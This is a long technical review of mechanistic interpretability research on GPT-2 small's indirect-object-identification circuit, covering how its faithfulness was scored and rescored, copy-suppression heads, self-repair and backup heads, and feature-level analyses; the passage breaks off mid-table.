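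Measured correlation is not always a good guide to steering, although it did very well in Huang and colleagues' test. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features most strongly associated with a behaviour did not give the best results. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared whole sparse autoencoders and found a gap between how interpretable their features are and how useful those features are for steering.

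Researchers have also begun to include interventions when they score descriptions. *FADE* (2025) combines three measures of how well a description matches a feature's activity with a fourth measure of the feature's effect on the output. It found that methods that rely on a single measure, such as OpenAI's simulation score, often give incomplete or misleading descriptions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) follows Gur-Arieh and colleagues in comparing text generated during interventions on the described feature with text generated during interventions on two random features.

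Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an AI agent that writes separate descriptions of what activates a feature, what it promotes and how the two are connected. A feature might activate on words about cats and promote words such as "cute". The agent tests and revises its descriptions for up to ten rounds. The score for an output description is the share of the total logit increase that falls on tokens matching the description, minus a penalty for matching tokens that the feature suppresses.

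On 100 features from Gemma 2, the agent's descriptions scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. However, the agent could revise its descriptions using the same score, and it processed about 150 times as many tokens per feature. Among features for which the agent had reliable descriptions of both what activated them and what they promoted, the two differed in meaning for 70.7%.

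## The IOI circuit and its recomputed scores

Unlike OpenAI's explanations, which describe neurons one at a time, a circuit is a claim about how multiple components work together. Researchers test it by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how well the circuit alone performs the task. For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues reported that 87% of GPT-2 small's performance remained. Other researchers later tested the same circuit with slightly different methods and got very different scores.

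### The task and the proposed algorithm

Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, which they filled with random names, places and objects. Each sentence mentions two people, repeats one of their names as the subject of the last clause, and stops where the other name should follow. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. The logit difference averaged 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one.

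The names can come in two orders. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the names (including the answer) are Mary, John, John, Mary, a pattern called ABBA. If the sentence starts with "When John and Mary" instead, the pattern is BABA.

Wang and colleagues proposed that the circuit's 26 attention heads (out of 144 in the model) find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. They sorted the heads into seven classes. The table shows the roles they proposed in the sentence about Mary and John, though later studies found further roles. A head's label gives its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from 0.

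| Class | Heads | Position | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Record that the token before was "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Attend to "went", the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
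| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Replace the name movers if these are ablated |

The circuit detects the repeated name in two ways. Duplicate token heads at the second "John" attend directly to the first one. Separately, previous token heads at "went" record that the preceding token was "John", and induction heads at the second "John" match the name to this record and attend to "went".

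S-inhibition heads move the result to the final "to", where the model makes its prediction. They change the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends, so that the name movers attend to "Mary" more than to either "John" and copy "Mary" to the output. To check that the name movers copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors for many names through each head's weights. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

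The S-inhibition heads could pass on either the name to avoid or the position to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, in which they had changed one kind of information but not the other. The results roughly fit a simple formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 if the heads carry the original position and −1 if they carry the reversed one, and t is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The position matters more than twice as much as the name. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the experiment gave −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

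When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by a surprisingly small 5%, because other heads took over. They then added eight heads to the circuit as backup name movers, choosing those with the largest effects after the ablation. Only four of the eight closely resemble ordinary name movers, and one attends mostly to the wrong name. The negative name movers are also puzzling, since they work against the correct answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model less confident and so reduce its loss when it is wrong.

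### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component. If the prediction changes, the head may have affected it directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate the connection from one head, the sender, to a chosen receiver. It takes four runs:

1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and record the activations.
2. Do the same for a sentence from the same template with three unrelated names.
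3. Run the IOI sentence again, but give the sender its activation from the second run and hold every other head at its activation from the first. Record what the receiver would compute.
4. Run the IOI sentence once more with the recorded value in the receiver, and let everything after it compute normally.

The last run's change in logit difference, averaged over more than 200 sentence pairs, measures how much the task depends on that connection.

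Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Patching the direct path from a head to the logits lowered the logit difference most for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which they called name movers, and raised it most for 10.7 and 11.10, which they called negative name movers. They then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, found the S-inhibition heads, and continued in this way to the early layers.

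They left the MLP layers running normally in all these experiments, and the circuit does not include any. Ablating any single MLP layer except the first made little difference, but ablating all the layers after the first together dropped the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore depend on MLP computations that the proposed algorithm does not describe.

### The published scores

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as |F(M) − F(C)|, where F(M) is the full model's average logit difference and F(C) is the circuit's, with every head outside the circuit mean ablated. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit's logit difference was about 3.10, or 87% of the model's.

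They did not consider this test sufficient. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits that run in parallel, and either one is enough for the task. A researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness but miss half of the mechanism. Removing the known circuit reveals the omission, because the model can still do the task.

Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness. For a set K of heads in the circuit, they removed K from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results:

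incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A complete circuit should have a small gap for every choice of K, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so only some could be tested. The gap was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. But a greedy search, which adds heads to K one at a time to make the gap as large as possible, found sets with a gap of up to 3.09.

This is a clear failure. With a few heads missing, the circuit and the model differed by 87% of the model's original logit difference. (The match with the 87% faithfulness score is a coincidence.) The sets of missing heads mixed different classes. One, for example, consisted of a negative name mover, an induction head and both previous token heads. Wang and colleagues could not tell from such sets what the circuit lacked.

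"Interpretability in the Wild" reported this result itself. Its introduction states that the circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests", and its abstract mentions remaining gaps. The paper had therefore disclosed the circuit's incompleteness before later critics discussed it, although people who cite only the 87% may overlook it.

A third criterion, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to contribute. For each head, Wang and colleagues found a situation in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original value. These tests also show that faithfulness can exceed 100%. When they removed both negative name movers, the circuit's logit difference rose from about 3.10 to 4.07, or 114% of the full model's.

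They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and three others. Its 13 heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit, so faithfulness alone gave no reason to include the other 13 heads. The simpler circuit did worse than the full one on completeness when tested with random subsets and whole classes of heads, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both.

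### Rescoring the same circuit

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the testing methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then varied the method for the IOI circuit, with these effects on its score:

| Choice | Original method | Alternative | Score with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | Heads (nodes) | Connections between components (edges) | Substantially higher |
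| Replacement value | Average over sentences with unrelated names | Value from one such sentence | Lower |
| Token positions | Those specified by the circuit | No distinction between positions | Lower |
| Sentences in the average | About seven per template | More sentences | Higher |
| Name order | ABBA and BABA together | Each order separately | Higher for BABA than ABBA |
| Summary over prompts | Ratio of averages | Average of ratios | Substantially higher |

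The choice between nodes and edges matters because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. That test still lets each head in the circuit influence every later head in it, including those it has no proposed connection to. Ablating edges removes these extra connections, so it matches the hypothesis more closely.

A stricter test, which ablates edges at the positions that the circuit specifies, raised the median score to well over 100%. Miller and colleagues found this concerning because this test best represents the original hypothesis. A score above 100% means that the isolated circuit favors the correct name more strongly than the full model does. Other parts of the model must normally weaken this effect, and a full account of the model would have to include them.

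Edge ablation does not always raise scores. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models on a task that requires copying a token from earlier in a sequence. Keeping all outgoing connections of a circuit's components, rather than only the selected ones, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In the IOI circuit, the extra connections seem to have lowered the logit difference instead.

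Resample ablation replaces activations with values from a single sentence, which brings in that sentence's particular names. Averaging over many sentences mostly removes them. The drop in the score was statistically significant for node ablation but not for edge ablation. The effect was large in another circuit that Miller and colleagues rescored, for the task of recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. With mean ablation of the whole model, about a third of the answers were right, the same as guessing. Resample ablation used activations from an athlete in a different sport, which pointed the model to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell to 0%.

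The difference between name orders also appears in circuits that an algorithm found. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-2 circuits containing 5% of the model's edges.

The study reports that a circuit found on ABBA sentences scored −0.12 on ABBA and 0.20 on BABA. A circuit found on BABA sentences scored −0.25 on ABBA and 0.12 on BABA. Both circuits scored higher on BABA, so the gap does not depend on which sentence order the researchers used to find the circuit.

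### Two ways to average

Let mᵢ be the full model's logit difference on prompt i, cᵢ the circuit's, and n the number of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged first and then divided:

ratio of averages = (c₁ + … + cₙ) / (m₁ + … + mₙ)

The alternative is to calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average the percentages:

average of ratios = (c₁/m₁ + … + cₙ/mₙ) / n

An invented example with two prompts shows how far apart they can be:

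| | Model | Circuit | Circuit as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 600% |
| Average | 2.55 | 2.30 | 90% (ratio of averages) or 340% (average of ratios) |

The circuit is closer to the model on the second prompt, where it is off by 0.5 instead of 1.0. But the model's logit difference there is so small that the error is a huge percentage of it, and that percentage dominates the average of ratios. The ratio of averages weights each prompt by the model's logit difference, so the second prompt gets only 2% of the weight.

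Neither formula reveals errors that cancel out. If the model's logit difference is 4 on two prompts and the circuit's is 7 on one and 1 on the other, both formulas give 100%, even though the circuit is off by 3 on each prompt. To see these errors, a researcher has to compare the logit differences on individual prompts.

Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's scores varied widely across prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommended reporting the worst case as well as the average.

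Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, replied that the extreme scores are mostly harmless. Their score divides by the change in the model's output between two versions of a prompt, so it also becomes extreme when this change is close to zero. In one example, about matching verbs to subjects, the circuit's error on a single prompt was 20 times the change in the model's output. They had searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so a poor fit between a circuit and prompts it wasn't found on could not explain the error.

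Relative errors tended to be largest, and absolute errors smaller, on prompts where the model's effect was smallest. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern for IOI. They recommend the ratio of averages, partly because it is less affected by large percentages on prompts where the model has little preference.

This is a good explanation for scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 3, the score is 30,000%. It seems less likely to explain all of the spread in the middle half of the prompts, since GPT-2 small usually prefers the correct name by a clear margin.

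### The correct circuit depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues also corrected an earlier test of automated circuit discovery. The test used models made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into the weights of a small transformer. Because the program is known, researchers can check whether an algorithm finds the right circuit.

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues tried three algorithms on two such models. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes edges that have little effect. Subnetwork probing learns which components it can ablate, and head importance scoring estimates each component's effect from gradients. None fully recovered the circuits that the researchers considered correct.

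One of the models reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4. An edge from the input to an attention head provides only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every string. Replacing its value with the value from another string changes nothing, so an algorithm that uses resample ablation can remove the edge. Setting the value to zero destroys the position information, so the edge is necessary under zero ablation.

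The supposedly correct circuits assumed zero ablation, while all three algorithms used resample ablation or an approximation of it. The test therefore penalised the algorithms for leaving out edges that had no effect under their own method. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits using resample ablation and adapted the two node-based algorithms to work with edges. All three then recovered both circuits perfectly.

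The correction shows that even when a model is fully known, researchers must choose an ablation method before they can say which circuit is correct. The perfect results came from two tiny compiled models, so they do not show that the algorithms work on GPT-2.

In the IOI sentences that Wang and colleagues averaged over, the next word should always be a name, so mean ablation preserves whatever makes the model output a name. The circuit only has to choose between names. With zero ablation, it would also need the components that determine that a name should come next. The two methods therefore test the circuit on different tasks, both of which Miller and colleagues consider legitimate.

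### How stable circuits are

More recent studies mostly use algorithms to find circuits, and the results can change with the data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small for individual prompts. An edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. The relative variation was larger with a popular gradient-based approximation.

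Méloux and colleagues then repeated the search for circuits on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges found in both circuits divided by the number found in at least one. It averaged 0.561 over three models and three tasks, including IOI. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 72% of their edges. They tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which means sharing about 89% of edges when the circuits are of equal size.

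Many of their circuits reproduced the full model's behavior poorly. On average, circuits found from resampled data gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of inputs. When they varied the search settings, the IOI circuits in one Llama model had only 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the model at least 69% of the time. These results are weak evidence about how stable a more faithful circuit would be. Wu and colleagues also developed another search method whose circuits overlapped as much or more when they changed the sample, so part of the instability comes from the original search method.

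The choice of algorithm can affect what a circuit contains more than the choice of task does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two circuit-finding algorithms on six tasks, including IOI, in five newer models. Circuits that the two algorithms found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for circuits that one of the algorithms found for different tasks.

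With that algorithm, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. The circuits used largely the same MLP blocks, so this result does not directly apply to the attention heads that Wang and colleagues identified. But it does suggest that a circuit can be necessary for IOI without being specific to it.

Different circuits may describe the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for their copying task, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits differed in structure, but edges found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups was enough to reach at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A circuit-finding algorithm may have several equally good edges to choose from, so low overlap between circuits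 does not by itself show that the model uses different mechanisms.

### Circuit size and the faithfulness threshold

The size of a circuit also depends on how faithful it has to be. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, trained two copies of GPT-2 small further, one normally and one on inputs altered to cause errors (adversarial training). Both copies still chose the correct name in more than 99% of IOI sentences. The table shows how many of the model's 32,491 edges their IOI circuits needed at each level of faithfulness:

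| Faithfulness | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

In the normally trained copy, 3% of the edges were enough for 85% faithfulness, but reaching 95% faithfulness took up to half of them. These figures are approximate because Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes. The normally trained copy needs fewer edges than the other copy at 70% faithfulness but more at 90%, so which copy seems to have the simpler circuit depends on the threshold.

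These percentages are on a different scale from the 87% for the original circuit. Wang and colleagues simply divided the circuit's logit difference, c, by the model's, m. Later studies often subtract a baseline b from both:

faithfulness = (c − b) / (m − b)

Arora and colleagues, for example, use the output with all the components ablated as the baseline. Elimadi uses the output when the two names in the sentence are swapped, which reverses the correct answer. In that case, b should be close to −m, and a circuit with no preference for either name would score about 50%. With c = 3.10 and m = 3.56, the original circuit's score would rise from 87% to about 93.5% with no change in its behaviour. A score of 85% in the table corresponds to about 70% on the original scale.

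### What an 87% score means

A logit difference of 3.10 makes the correct name about 22 times as probable as the wrong one, compared with 35 times for the full model. The 26 heads are enough to make the correct name much more probable in an average sentence, as long as the MLP layers are left intact and the other heads are fixed at their average outputs.

The 13% missing from the circuit's 87% score is the net effect of components that raise the logit difference and others that lower it, so the score does not measure how much of the mechanism researchers have found. The 13-head circuit came closer to the model despite having half as many heads as the full circuit, and removing the two negative heads pushed the score above 100%. The score is also not the percentage of prompts the circuit gets right. The completeness test is more informative about how much remains unexplained, and its greedy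 version found large gaps.

The rescoring by Miller and colleagues undermined the use of 87% as a fixed property of the circuit. That score can be compared with another circuit's only if both come from the same ablation method, averaging formula and baseline. The rescoring did not show that the circuit's heads are unimportant for the task. The evidence that name movers copy names, for instance, comes from separate experiments on their attention and weights.

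## What later studies found the IOI heads do

Wang and colleagues could only guess why two heads lower the score of the correct name, why other heads take over when the name movers are ablated, and what the S-inhibition heads pass on about the position of the repeated name. Later studies tested each guess, some on GPT-2 small and some on other models.

### Negative name movers suppress copying

Wang and colleagues guessed that the two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the correct name to help the model "hedge" against being wrong. This guess does not cover when the heads act or which predictions they change.

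McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text similar to GPT-2's training data. They concluded that its main role is to stop the model from repeating earlier words too readily, and described this in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love" again.
2. The head attends from the current position back to the earlier "love".
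3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for other tokens, such as "war".

The same steps explain head 10.7's behavior in the IOI task. The name movers in layer 9 raise the logit of "Mary", which appears earlier in the sentence, so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. On ordinary text this often removes a wrong prediction, but in IOI sentences the copied name is always the right answer, so the head appears counterproductive.

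McDougall and colleagues checked how common this is by sampling from the 5% of predictions where the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of its total benefit to the model. In the sample, 80% of predictions met their criteria for all three steps.

They also tested the second and third steps on the head's weights. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated how the head would change the logits if it attended only to that token. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the", which writers have to repeat.

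For the second step, they gave the head an input representing the prediction of one token and calculated which token in the vocabulary it would attend to most. For 95.7% of tokens, the head attended most to the predicted token itself. A head that simply matches identical tokens might also pass this test, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to produce logits. But the match was much weaker when the input represented a token the model had just read rather than one it was predicting.

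### How much of head 10.7 this explains

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. For each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit. They did this only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the head's output from all other tokens with averages. They measured how far the model's predictions moved using the KL divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical:

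share explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept / divergence with the head's direct effect ablated)

The result was 76.9%. Other ways of measuring the same head gave quite different figures:

| Measure | Share explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Average change in loss | 82% |
| Average size of the change in loss, ignoring its direction | 45% |
| KL divergence, with attention recalculated from the predictions alone | 25% |

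The last row is a stricter test of the second step. The researchers replaced the head's real attention to strongly predicted tokens with attention calculated only from how strongly the model was predicting each earlier token. The share rose to 61% after they included related words, such as "prison" for "prisons", and fitted two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The three steps therefore describe what the head writes better than what determines its attention.

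McDougall and colleagues also applied the two halves of this ablation to other late heads. Many scored above 50%, although none matched head 10.7 on the full test. So a good part of head 10.7's 76.9% score does not depend on the head being a copy suppressor.

The guess that these heads hedge may still be right about their effect. Head 10.7's direct contribution makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, while most other heads make it more overconfident. McDougall and colleagues list reducing overconfidence as one of three possible reasons such heads form during training, but do not choose among them.

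The name "negative name mover" is too narrow. On repeated sequences of random tokens, which contain no grammar or indirect objects, head 10.7 lowers the logit of the token that would continue the repetition more strongly than any other head in the model. Head 11.10 also suppresses copies, but it has less to suppress once head 10.7 has lowered a token's logit. When researchers ablate head 10.7, head 11.10 suppresses more.

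### Why the model still works without its name movers

The same kind of interaction helps explain why ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Backup name movers take over in this case, and Wang and colleagues conjectured that they exist because of dropout, a training technique that discourages a network from relying on any single component by setting random activations to zero.

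Some of the compensation, which later papers call self-repair, comes from the negative heads. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less copying to suppress. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that head 10.7 slightly raised the logit difference after the ablation. McDougall and colleagues measured the change in each later component's contribution as a share of the total change, and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39%.

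According to McDougall and colleagues, the backup heads, by contrast, normally attend less to a name that the name movers have copied. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to that name more and copy it themselves.

The researchers did not identify what most of the backup heads respond to. Removing the residual stream direction that raises the logit of "Mary" from the name movers' output barely changed what these backup heads did, so they must be responding to something else that the name movers write.

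### Self-repair in models trained without dropout

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a language model from the Chinchilla family that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. The model has 7 billion weights, about 56 times as many as GPT-2 small. They ablated one attention layer at a time on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

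McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance. Its direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's answer. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer is ablated and the change passes through all later layers. For most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers. When they ablated layers in the middle of the network, later layers compensated for about 70% of the lost logit.

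This compensation had two sources. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more than usual, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Some MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the leading answer also lowered it less after the ablation, much like copy suppression. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from these MLP layers.

McGrath and colleagues wrote that they had disproved the dropout conjecture. Their result shows that a model can develop self-repair without dropout, but not whether dropout influenced the backup heads in GPT-2 small, a different model doing a different task. To test that, one would need to train GPT-2 small with and without dropout and compare the two. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training itself might occasionally break components and so reward robustness.

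Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair outside special tasks. They ablated individual heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families while the models processed general text. The Pythia models are relevant to the conjecture because, as McDougall and colleagues note, their training did not use dropout. Rushing and Nanda defined

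self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of all three model families showed self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens there was almost none, and for others the model did better without the head. The near-complete recovery in the IOI task is therefore not typical of head ablations.

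### Repair as a side effect of rescaling

Rushing and Nanda found that some self-repair requires no response from any other head or neuron. Before a model computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual vector by a number proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually makes the vector shorter. The model then divides the remaining contributions by a smaller number, which makes them larger.

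Let r be the old divisor divided by the new one. For a head in the last layer, with no other components responding, the result is

change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect

If r is 1.02, the original logit is 10 and the head's direct effect was 1, the logit changes by 0.2 − 1.02 = −0.82 instead of −1, so rescaling offsets nearly a fifth of the loss. Across many layers and models, it offset around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda consider the 30% figure rough because they had to cap extreme values on individual tokens.

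They also traced part of the MLP layers' response to small groups of neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. In the largest Llama model they tested, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases where that head mattered most. The neurons that did this varied between prompts.

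Neither mechanism requires the network to have learned to compensate for missing parts. Ablation also creates combinations of activations that may never occur in normal use, and Rushing and Nanda warn that some apparent repair may be an uninteresting consequence of these combinations.

Their findings also changed the interpretation of the backup name movers. These heads sometimes move names on general text even when nothing has been ablated. They also began to move names in the IOI task when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Several heads can apparently move names, and the later ones stay mostly inactive when an earlier one has already done so.

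This suggests that the backups are ordinary name-moving heads that happen to be inactive on the IOI sentences, rather than heads that exist to replace others. It would also explain the backups without invoking dropout. Rushing and Nanda present the general version of this idea, in which each layer improves on a running guess, as speculative. They observed that previous token heads and induction heads do not seem to be repaired, so the idea cannot apply to every kind of head.

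### Finding backups by ablating twice

Self-repair makes backup heads hard to find. While the name movers are working, ablating a backup has little effect, just as if the head were irrelevant. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proposed measuring each head's effect twice, with the name movers in place and with them removed:

growth = effect of ablating the head without the name movers − effect of ablating it with them

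They measured the effect on the model's whole output distribution, so the method can be used without knowing which name is correct. A researcher still has to specify which heads to remove first.

Gong and colleagues tested whether this score would pick out the eight backup heads listed by Wang and colleagues from the 141 heads other than the name movers. The table shows how often a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head, where guessing would give 50%:

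| Basis of the ranking | Backup ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Best score using only the intact model | 66.5% |
| Best score using only the model without name movers | 76.7% |
| Growth between the two | 94.1% |

The result depended on which heads were removed. Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads whose removal disturbed the model about as much, but removing these instead reduced the figure from 94.1% to 40%. With the original heads removed, holding the LayerNorm divisors fixed raised the figure to 98.3%, and the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth. LayerNorm rescaling therefore explains little of what the backup heads do in this task.

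The score is high partly because Wang and colleagues had chosen their eight backup heads by a criterion similar to the test's. They looked for heads with a large direct effect after removing the name movers, and they described their cutoff as arbitrary.

A second experiment depends less on those labels. In Gong and colleagues' setup, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the listed backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond to the removal, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Holding the eight heads with the highest growth instead lowered it by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random-head figure varied widely between runs. The heads with the highest growth therefore account for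 much of the repair.

The method also reduced the circuit's incompleteness under one kind of ablation, removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues compared how much the circuit and the full model each lost from this ablation. The two losses differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.30 with the original eight backups and 0.24 with the eight chosen by growth. The largest gaps in the original paper, up to 3.09, came from removing mixtures of different heads, which this comparison does not cover.

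The evidence is weaker beyond the name movers. The researchers compared growth with directly measured repair in 12 further tests, including some on S-inhibition and induction heads. The two agreed in direction in 11 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, so a head's growth score would be a poor guide to how much it repairs in these cases.

### What the position signal contains

The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from "John" mainly by passing on information about position. Wang and colleagues traced this information to the duplicate token and induction heads. Altering only the position information in those heads' outputs reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as altering it in the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its positions had less than 8% of that effect.

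They expected the signal to be mostly the distance between the first and second "John". As evidence, they took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from sentences with a longer opening, which moves every name to a later position but keeps that distance the same. The logit difference rose only from 3.56 to 3.57.

That experiment rules out absolute position but not every alternative to distance. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the first "John" is six tokens before the second and follows "and". If the sentence starts with "When John and Mary", the first "John" is eight tokens before the second and precedes "and". A longer opening changes neither the distance between the two "John" tokens nor the order of "and" and the first "John", and all 15 of the original templates join the two names with "and".

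Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few features, on the output of every attention layer in GPT-2 small. About 20 features were active on an average token in layer 5, which contains three of the circuit's four induction heads. The features involved in the IOI task suggested that the position signal records whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and".

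Kissane and colleagues tested this by patching in activations from other sentences that preserved the name's position relative to "and". The model recovered 93% of its logit difference. Replacing "and" with "alongside" weakened the signal, although the names stayed in the same order.

This result is plausible given how induction heads work. At the second "John", an induction head attends to the token that came after the first "John". That token is "and" if the sentence starts with "When John and Mary", and "went" if it starts with "When Mary and John". This token is enough to distinguish the two orders without calculating distance.

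### Different features for the two name orders

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, traced features through the whole model, separately for each name order. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs and replaced each MLP layer with a transcoder, a similar network that predicts the layer's output from its input using a few features. With the attention weights held fixed, each active feature contributes a definite amount to later features. They could trace these contributions back from the predicted name without ablating anything, and so without triggering self-repair.

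Seven of the ten heads they list are among the 26 in the original circuit and have the same roles. However, the features that passed through these heads were completely different between the two sentences they examined.

In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the token "Mary" activates a feature for a person or thing that comes after "and". The second "John" activates an induction feature, because "and" followed the first "John". At the final "to", another feature combines this information and makes the name movers attend to the name after "and", which is "Mary".

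This cannot work if the sentence starts with "When Mary and John", since the answer comes before "and". This kind of transformer attends only to the current and earlier tokens, so its activations at "Mary" cannot depend on the "and" that follows. Instead, "Mary" activates a feature for a name or object that is likely to be a main topic of the text. The repeated "John" suppresses the route to the name after "and", and the name movers attend to the main topic, "Mary".

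The second route is less specific. Ge and colleagues point out that another prominent name earlier in the text would activate the same feature and could also be a reasonable answer.

Both feature studies base their explanations on the role of "and" instead of distance, but the strength of their evidence differs. Kissane and colleagues tested their interpretation with interventions. Ge and colleagues interpret one pair of sentences in detail, but they call parts of that interpretation non-rigorous and acknowledge that it might not generalise. If it does, the two routes could be one reason why the circuit scores differently on ABBA and BABA sentences, though neither study tested this.

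Kissane and colleagues inspected features for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles, so a head's label can leave out much of what the head does. The same head can carry different information in two sentences, and a circuit diagram that lists only heads would look the same for both.

### What the revisions needed from the original release

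None of these revisions depended on rerunning the code that came with the IOI paper. Most needed the public weights of GPT-2 small and information printed in the paper, such as the form of the sentences and the list of heads:

| Study | Models | What it used from the IOI work |
|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues | Mainly GPT-2 small | Task and head labels |
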